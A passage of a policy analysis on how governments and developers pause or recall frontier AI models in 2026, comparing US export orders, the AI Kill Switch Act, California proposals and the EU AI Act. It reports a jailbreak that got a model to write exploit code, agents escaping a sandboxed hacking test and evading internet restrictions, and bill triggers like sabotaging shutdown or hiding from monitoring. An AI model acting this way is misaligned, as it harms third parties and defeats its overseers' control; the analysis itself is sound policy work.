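Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier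 models, including those from other companies.

The government acted the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own statement give the times, all in Eastern time:

- **Early on Friday 12 June.** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.
- **1 pm.** According to a source on Anthropic's side, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, without explaining the threat.
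- **5:21 pm.** Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad.
- **About 10 pm.** Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick warned that Anthropic could face criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic left its other models running.

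The Commerce Department never formally told Anthropic to cut off Americans. But when Chief Executive Dario Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The formal wording understates what the government wanted, as the word "voluntary" does in many recalls.

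### Did Anthropic have a chance to act first?

In a typical recall, the company and the agency negotiate first, and the agency orders a recall only if the talks fail. Anthropic received its order after less than a day of phone calls, and most of the negotiation came afterwards.

The two sides disagree about those calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order reluctantly after he refused (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. A source on Anthropic's side told Fortune that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline.

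Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic may well have refused a demand for a voluntary withdrawal that it thought unjustified and had hardly any time to consider.

The closest recall case is Triangle, the kratom seller, which also had only about a day before its first order. But the FDA had positive laboratory tests by then, and it had to offer Triangle a hearing. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern. Triangle had also withheld its records from investigators, whereas a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. But administration officials claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

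That order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, may help explain why the threat failed that afternoon. It set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. No American company had ever received an export order of this kind for a frontier model. Anthropic therefore had some reason to think officials were bluffing until they carried out the threat.

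### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies exporting semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

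Neither fits the order very well. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere, including American allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that "without precedent". It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they never receive the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

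The government's best reply is probably that remote access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the rules on exports to foreign nationals inside the United States already exempt object code, the compiled form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

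Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

Anthropic complied all the same. The order took effect at once, so unlike Zen Magnets, the company could not have kept selling during a lawsuit, even one it was likely to win. It had also applied to list its shares, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and a criminal case would have worried investors.

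The government may have had its own reasons to settle before a court examined the order, though no official has said so. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it followed the government's own assessment of the risk.

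Such letters are confidential, so other developers could have received one without the public knowing. In June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter from House members asking the department whether it had sent any other such letters or planned to.

The order did not forbid training, but Mayer Brown warns that the licence requirement, read broadly, could also apply to foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems. Many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad, so an order about access could have slowed the company's research too.

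### How the talks ended the ban

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, the Miami Herald reported. By Tuesday, the talks had stalled.

The government's first demand may have been one obstacle. Officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build those. Anthropic had warned at Fable's launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks.

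The talks then moved to narrower questions about how the model behaved. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took a larger part and went through the details with government specialists. Anthropic thought it had already solved the problem, but a US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency did not consider the first changes good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the agencies gradually approved them.

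On 26 June Lutnick let a set of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

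Anthropic agreed to several things in return. It trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The cost is that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) the company also made four commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before release;
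- to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick described the bargain more briefly. As Frenkel and Swanson reported, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

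Anthropic did not concede that Fable had been unusually dangerous. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. The government says it ran tests too but has not published them, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of results.

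If Anthropic is right that hackers could have used other models for the same purpose, the ban protected few people while it lasted. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. On that view, a jailbreak that reveals little today might lead to one that unlocks much more. Either way, the new classifier deals with only one reported technique, whereas officials reportedly asked for unbreakable safeguards.

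The recall cases ended in similar compromises. Zucker paid for a Buckyballs recall while denying that the magnets were hazardous, and Anthropic changed its model while denying that the jailbreak mattered. But Anthropic's commitments go well beyond repairing the product, because they cover models it has not built yet. The executive order had made early government access voluntary for all developers, but Anthropic promised it just after seeing what could happen otherwise. This looks rather like the arm-twisting that Noah objected to at the FDA, although Anthropic says that some of the commitments continue work it was already doing with the government.

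The company can't easily tell what would bring the controls back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A company that signs an FDA consent decree also gives the agency power over its future conduct, but a court enforces the decree.

Anthropic objected more to how the government acted than to the idea that it could act. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described what had happened as "recalling a commercial model". It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

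### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6. The request came through the national cyber director's staff and the office that advises the president on science and technology. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* reported that Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve it before its release.

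OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026). Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". He wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and as a short-term step that should not become the norm.

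Reporters who covered the request did not describe any threat. A threat was hardly necessary, because the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier and Fable was still offline. An administration official had told Axios at the time that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) quotes a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 to be on a par with Mythos.

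OpenAI's explanation also suggests that it took the possibility of an order seriously. OpenAI called the limited launch "the strongest path to broader availability", which makes little sense unless it expected a full launch against the government's wishes to go worse. It may also have wanted to influence the testing scheme that officials were drafting under the executive order. These motives are hard to separate, because a company that wants to help write the rules usually also wants to avoid a fight with the officials writing them.

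The limit ended on 9 July, when OpenAI released the model to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. FDA staff make a similar distinction when they informally recommend a recall but deny requesting one.

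A food company in that position can read Section 423 to see what the FDA could do next. OpenAI had only the Anthropic order as a guide, and its lawyers could not be sure the order was legal. Kessler was more open about the connection a week after the launch. When a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route.

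The GPT-5.6 delay was not a recall in the ordinary sense, because the public did not have the model yet. This made it much easier for OpenAI to agree. It launched 13 days late and kept its partners in the meantime, while Anthropic had to take a product away from customers who had already built it into their work. A developer therefore has more reason to accept a request before a launch than after one, and officials who want cooperation have good reason to ask early.

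### The pauses that developers announced themselves

The pauses that stopped training began with accidents inside the companies. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

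Anthropic had a similar problem, disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. An agent got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. The company stopped that run and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned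 for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

No published account appears to show that an official threatened either company with an order before these pauses. Trump was publicly arguing against slowing down, and said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The companies did face other pressure. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, and at the end of that month an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. Both companies also knew what had happened to Fable. But they had strong reasons of their own to stop, because their agents were breaking into other people's systems and they might be held responsible for the damage.

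The two kinds of pause also dealt with different dangers. In June the government worried about what customers might do with a model, so it restricted access. In the later incidents the models did the damage themselves while companies were training or testing them, so restricting customer access would not have solved the problem. Officials also have a harder time asking for the second kind of pause, because they may not know what a company is training until it tells them.

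On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If a company breaks it, the government gains no new power to order a pause.

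Anthropic's separate deal from June gives the government more leverage, because the Commerce Department can try to reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks its commitments. Unless Congress passes one of the proposed shutdown laws, this may be the government's strongest publicly known means of controlling a developer's releases. However, it depends on a reading of export law that no court is known to have approved.

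## Would AI developers agree to pauses if a law could compel them?

A large AI developer would probably agree to take a model offline for a few weeks if officials could otherwise order it offline the same day. It would have less reason to agree to stop training, because officials may not know what it is training and its rivals would carry on. No American law yet gives officials a clear power to order either kind of pause. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed such a federal law, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has published recommendations for a state law. The European Union's AI Act already lets officials have a model taken off the European market.

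| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in a House committee | Not binding until the legislature acts | Law since 2024 |
| Trigger | A serious incident that has already happened outside testing | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | The European Commission |
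| Does it bind before review? | Yes | Yes, unless a court suspends it | Normally yes, unless a court suspends it |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing | For the legislature to set | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a response in proportion to the danger, such as slowing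 the model or cutting off its users. The developer would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would give officials no direct access to the developer's servers.

An order could follow if a model:

- sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut down;
- concealed its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage by conduct that nobody intended;
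- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. AI systems quite often do things people didn't want, so officials would have a lot of discretion over which cases to take up.

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order, so the model could be offline for a week before the developer heard back. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

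The bill's emergency clause requires a finding that an incident "has occurred", so the power is narrower than its sponsors' press release suggests. The release refers to systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, which suggests that officials could act on a risk alone. It also cites the events of 12 June, when the government took Anthropic's models offline. The bill would probably not have covered that case, because nobody had reported any damage from the jailbreak.

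The bill might not have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face either. It excludes incidents during red-teaming (staged attacks that test a model for weaknesses) and other structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could reply that the agents had left the controlled environment that is part of the bill's definition of red-teaming, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so its drafters could hardly have had that accident in mind.

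The bill does not mention orders to stop training. The actions it lists, such as ending inference (running the model to answer requests) or cutting off users, affect models already in use. Officials could order other proportionate steps, but a model still in training usually falls outside the definition because it has no outside customers.

The revenue test may leave another gap. A developer must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If a court took "technology" to mean one particular model, the law could not cover a model launched in June until the following January, and the model might be obsolete by then. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close this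 gap by rule.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists cosponsors from both parties, though most are Democrats. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he can reintroduce it in the new Congress, when his party will control the House and he will be its fourth-ranking leader there. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the new Congress will probably be more open to AI legislation, but President Trump could still veto it.

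### California's recommendations

Newsom ordered the California report in September 2026. Two years earlier he had vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to build a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency published the recommendations on 16 November.

California's officials could act earlier than the federal government could under Lieu's bill. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, but neither would have to have happened yet. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that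 removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.

The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not deal with the problem itself, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. This first chance to act resembles the FDA's notification of opportunity. However, the accounts of the report do not mention a formal letter or a deadline, so a developer might not know how long it had.

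The plan would also require developers to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to stop a training run. Independent experts would regularly test these procedures and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the current 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

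The legislature would have to turn all this into law. It returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. For now the state relies mainly on SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. The state can also sue, and in the week of the CalMatters report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

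Congress might override a California law. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed leaving stricter state laws in place. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the original version does not clearly bar states from ordering shutdowns, but a state that could not require incident reports would find it harder to justify a shutdown order.

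### The European Union's power

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so the request resembles the FDA's notification of opportunity more than its ordinary recall requests, which a company can lawfully refuse.

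The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything. During these talks, the provider of a model with "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable models, can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the case.

American officials had no such procedure when they settled with Anthropic in June, and the company's promises were not binding. A European settlement would be closer to an FDA consent decree, and somewhat safer for the developer because it would know which commitments it had to keep.

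The power to withdraw or recall a model applies to the European market. A developer could comply and still sell the model in the United States, or train its successor there. It could also delay its European launch, which would protect Europeans from misuse within Europe but not from attacks that come from elsewhere.

### What would it cost to refuse?

The maximum daily fine in the Kill Switch Act is small beside a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic took in about $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026). That is about $184 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be 11 per cent of daily revenue. Based on the quarterly figures in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), the same fine would have been 38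 per cent in the first quarter and 16 per cent in the second, so a fixed fine quickly becomes a weaker deterrent for a company growing this fast.

The European fine rises with a company's turnover. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, 3 per cent of its turnover for the year would be about $1.5 billion, or about eight days' revenue. That is the maximum for the whole breach, whereas the American fine would add up to the same amount after 75 days.

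If fines were the only sanction, some developers might pay them and carry on. A company that kept more than 11 cents of each dollar of sales after running costs would lose less by paying $20 million a day than by obeying an order to withdraw all its models. But the bill would also let the Secretary refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to enforce the order. Few large companies would defy a judge. Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours, although it had good grounds to contest it.

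How quickly an order takes effect matters more than the size of the fine. Zen Magnets could sell the same magnets for eight years while its case ran, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. If an order had to wait for a hearing and an appeal, the developer could sell the model for most of its useful life and then lose almost nothing by withdrawing it. Orders under all three powers would normally apply during court review, so the developer could not gain much by drawing out the case.

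The bargaining model from the recall cases shows how much a law that could compel pauses would change a developer's decision. Suppose officials ask a developer to withdraw an AI model for two weeks, and the model earns $50 million a day after running costs. Agreeing costs the developer $700 million. If it refuses and officials issue an order, the model stays offline for four weeks, which costs $1.4 billion. The developer compares the certain cost of agreeing with the expected cost of refusing.

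| Circumstances | Cost of agreeing | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of an order that binds at once | $700m | $840m | Pause |
| 60% chance, but the order takes effect a year later, when withdrawing the model costs only $100m | $700m | $60m | Refuse |
| 60% chance, but the developer can ignore the order and pay $20m a day for four weeks | $700m | $336m | Refuse |
| 30% chance of an order that binds at once | $700m | $420m | Refuse |
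| 30% chance, and refusing also costs $300m in lost trust | $700m | $720m | Pause |
| The same, but rivals take customers during a pause, so each day costs $80m | $1,120m | $972m | Refuse |

The example assumes that an ordered pause lasts twice as long as an agreed one. The gap was smaller in June. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days late after a request, while Fable was offline for about 19 days after an order. If each day cost the same and nothing else mattered, a developer facing those two outcomes would agree only if it thought an order was at least 68 per cent likely. In practice, OpenAI's pause also cost less per day, because the company could keep working with selected partners.

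The chance of an order depends heavily on the legal trigger. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would be close to zero before an incident, so a developer whose model had only done badly in a safety test could refuse to hold it back without fearing an order under that law. California's trigger would let officials credibly threaten an order before an incident, if the evidence were strong enough. The federal government might still use export controls, as it did with Anthropic, but a developer would have to guess whether a court would uphold them.

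### Where the comparison with recalls holds

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and those that can must deal with the same officials repeatedly. A developer that fights the government over one model will probably need its cooperation on the next. Peloton was in this position in 2021, unlike Zen Magnets and Triangle, which had few other products to protect.

The leading developers also have reputations to lose. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, after seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk factor in the prospectus concerns the company's own models, which Anthropic says have taken harmful actions that nobody directed. Investors who have read that would probably take a government warning about a Claude model seriously. By September, more than 11,900 customers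 were each paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Many will have built Claude into their work and would much prefer a planned withdrawal to an overnight one.

A pause need not alarm investors if the company seems to control it. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The shares rose 5 per cent that day, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Amodei's essay also described how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, the shares did not fall, whereas Peloton's fell 14.5 per cent on the day of its recall.

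Officials depend on AI companies for information, just as they depend on the companies involved in recalls. In June the government needed Anthropic's engineers to explain and change the safeguards, and Anthropic needed the agencies to approve the changes, so both had a reason to keep talking. Relying on a company for information can also favour the company, which could delay an order by handing over data slowly, as some food companies did.

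Outside auditors would help only if they were independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The California report therefore suggests that the state could assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them.

### Where it breaks down

When Peloton recalled its treadmill, other manufacturers could sell more of theirs, which were not necessarily dangerous. But when an AI developer pauses a risky model, its rivals may be building models with the same risks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial", since the leading American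 developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The CPSC had a milder version of this problem with magnets and needed a general rule to deal with Zen's competitors. A pause that stops anyone from building a dangerous kind of model would also need a rule. Developers could not easily arrange such a pause without the government, because competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law.

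Training is much harder to observe than a product on sale. Officials could test Triangle's kratom by taking samples from a shop, but they can't sample a model that is still in training. Unless the developer reports a training run, officials may not know there is anything to pause. Under California's plan, companies would disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research. The cloud companies that help prepare the containment procedures might be a second source of information. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers access to its new models on nearly the same terms as its employees, but the company can presumably withdraw that access.

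Pausing training may be cheaper at first than withdrawing a model. Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, and it must pay much of that whether or not it uses the machines. During a training pause it could serve customers with some of them, but withdrawing its main models would cut the income that pays for them. The cost of a training pause comes later, when rivals release better models. That may be why Anthropic was willing to delay pretraining by six weeks but has not offered to stop for a year.

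Some models cannot be recalled. The California report acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable a model already running on independent servers, and an agreement with the developer would not help either. Lieu's bill would also exempt models offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer that offered a model as a free download and earned little from it might never meet the revenue test.

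Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. Withdrawing Claude would stop further copying but would not undo what those laboratories had already learned.

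No official wants people to keep eating contaminated food during a recall, but the American government wants its leading AI developers to stay ahead. Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", and he sees AI development as a competition with China. Under Lieu's bill, a member of his cabinet would decide whether to order a shutdown. A developer might reasonably expect the White House to overrule an order that would make the country lose its lead.

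That expectation would have been wrong in June, when the same administration took Fable offline within a day of hearing about the jailbreak. It evidently considered the hacking risk more urgent than the commercial damage. A request to slow recursive self-improvement would be a harder case for the administration, because the research that worries safety experts is also the fastest way to stay ahead.

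### What supporters, developers and opponents expect

Groups including ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation support the Kill Switch Act. One statement in the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Another predicts that developers with reliable controls will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. That prediction is optimistic, since many companies already have some of these controls. But the duty to build them would be useful even if officials never issued an order, because a developer that can disable one ability of a model can accept a much smaller pause than one that has to turn off the whole service.

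Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the power fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and more likely to misuse it. The July breach supports his point about speed in one respect. Hugging Face reported it about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so officials would not have known whom to order. The June order supports his point about misuse, since Anthropic said it had received no written evidence.

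But the June order also weakens the case against a statute, because officials shut down two models without one. Lieu's bill would at least define what triggers an order, set a deadline for reconsideration and name a court. It would not give the developer a hearing before the order took effect, or even the prompt hearing afterwards that the FDA must offer a food company.

Thierer also expects regulation to create a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and doing no more. That objection applies more to California's plan, which includes detailed safety standards, than to the federal bill, which mainly requires a working off switch. CPSC rules probably have some of this effect on ordinary products, but a product that meets them can still be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous. California's emergency power would work similarly.

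Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries that supporters of these powers put a great deal of effort into controlling AI and very little into controlling the regulator. He also thinks rules for the biggest developers let those companies shape the law and shut out newcomers. Lieu's bill avoids some of this by exempting companies below the revenue threshold, but it can't protect a small company that builds its product on a large developer's model and loses access to that model when an order takes effect.

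Anthropic has gone furthest among the developers in accepting legal compulsion. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the principles would let the authorities block a model's release, training or internal use, through a clear procedure, if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

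Amodei nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. So he accepts orders against particular models and a speed limit for everyone, but not a general halt. Anthropic was more guarded about the California report. Its chief global affairs officer said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation, but he did not mention the shutdown power in his published remarks.

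Other developers may be less willing. Several of the largest fought SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required them to build a kill switch. The accidents of summer 2026 may have changed some minds, but it is easy for developers to support regulation before anyone knows what an order would look like.

Some critics think Anthropic concedes too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even its best practices inadequate. He adds that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to in ways outsiders cannot easily see. Voluntary recalls are similarly hard to tell from coerced ones.

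Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the government's AI standards centre and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, would probably have developers slow down now, well before an emergency, so that companies and governments have time to build the security and oversight they would need to stop later. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build as fast and as carelessly as they can. If he is right, an emergency power is of little use without that preparation.

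### When would an agreement be enough?

Officials are most likely to negotiate a pause when they ask one large developer to hold back one model for a short time and have the legal power to order the same pause immediately. They would have a better chance if they gave the developer evidence it could check for itself and explained clearly what it must fix. The June talks with Anthropic progressed after they turned to narrower technical questions. A request made before launch, like the one to OpenAI, is also easier to accept than a request to withdraw a released model.

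Lawmakers could encourage developers to agree to pauses by copying the FDA's procedure for food recalls. Officials would send the developer their evidence in writing and give it a day or two to pause the model. If it refused, they could order the model offline and offer a hearing within two days. California's plan already gives the developer the first chance to act, but the Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary issue an order without first asking the developer to act. The EU has the most developed system for settling a case, because the Commission can make a provider's offer binding.

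Officials would probably need an order when a developer depends on a single model, does not accept that it is dangerous, or expects the government to lose interest. They would also need one if a model was causing damage and the developer was slow to respond, since the harm would grow during talks. An order might help even a willing developer, because its managers could tell investors and customers that they had no choice, and the government would share the blame for the disruption.

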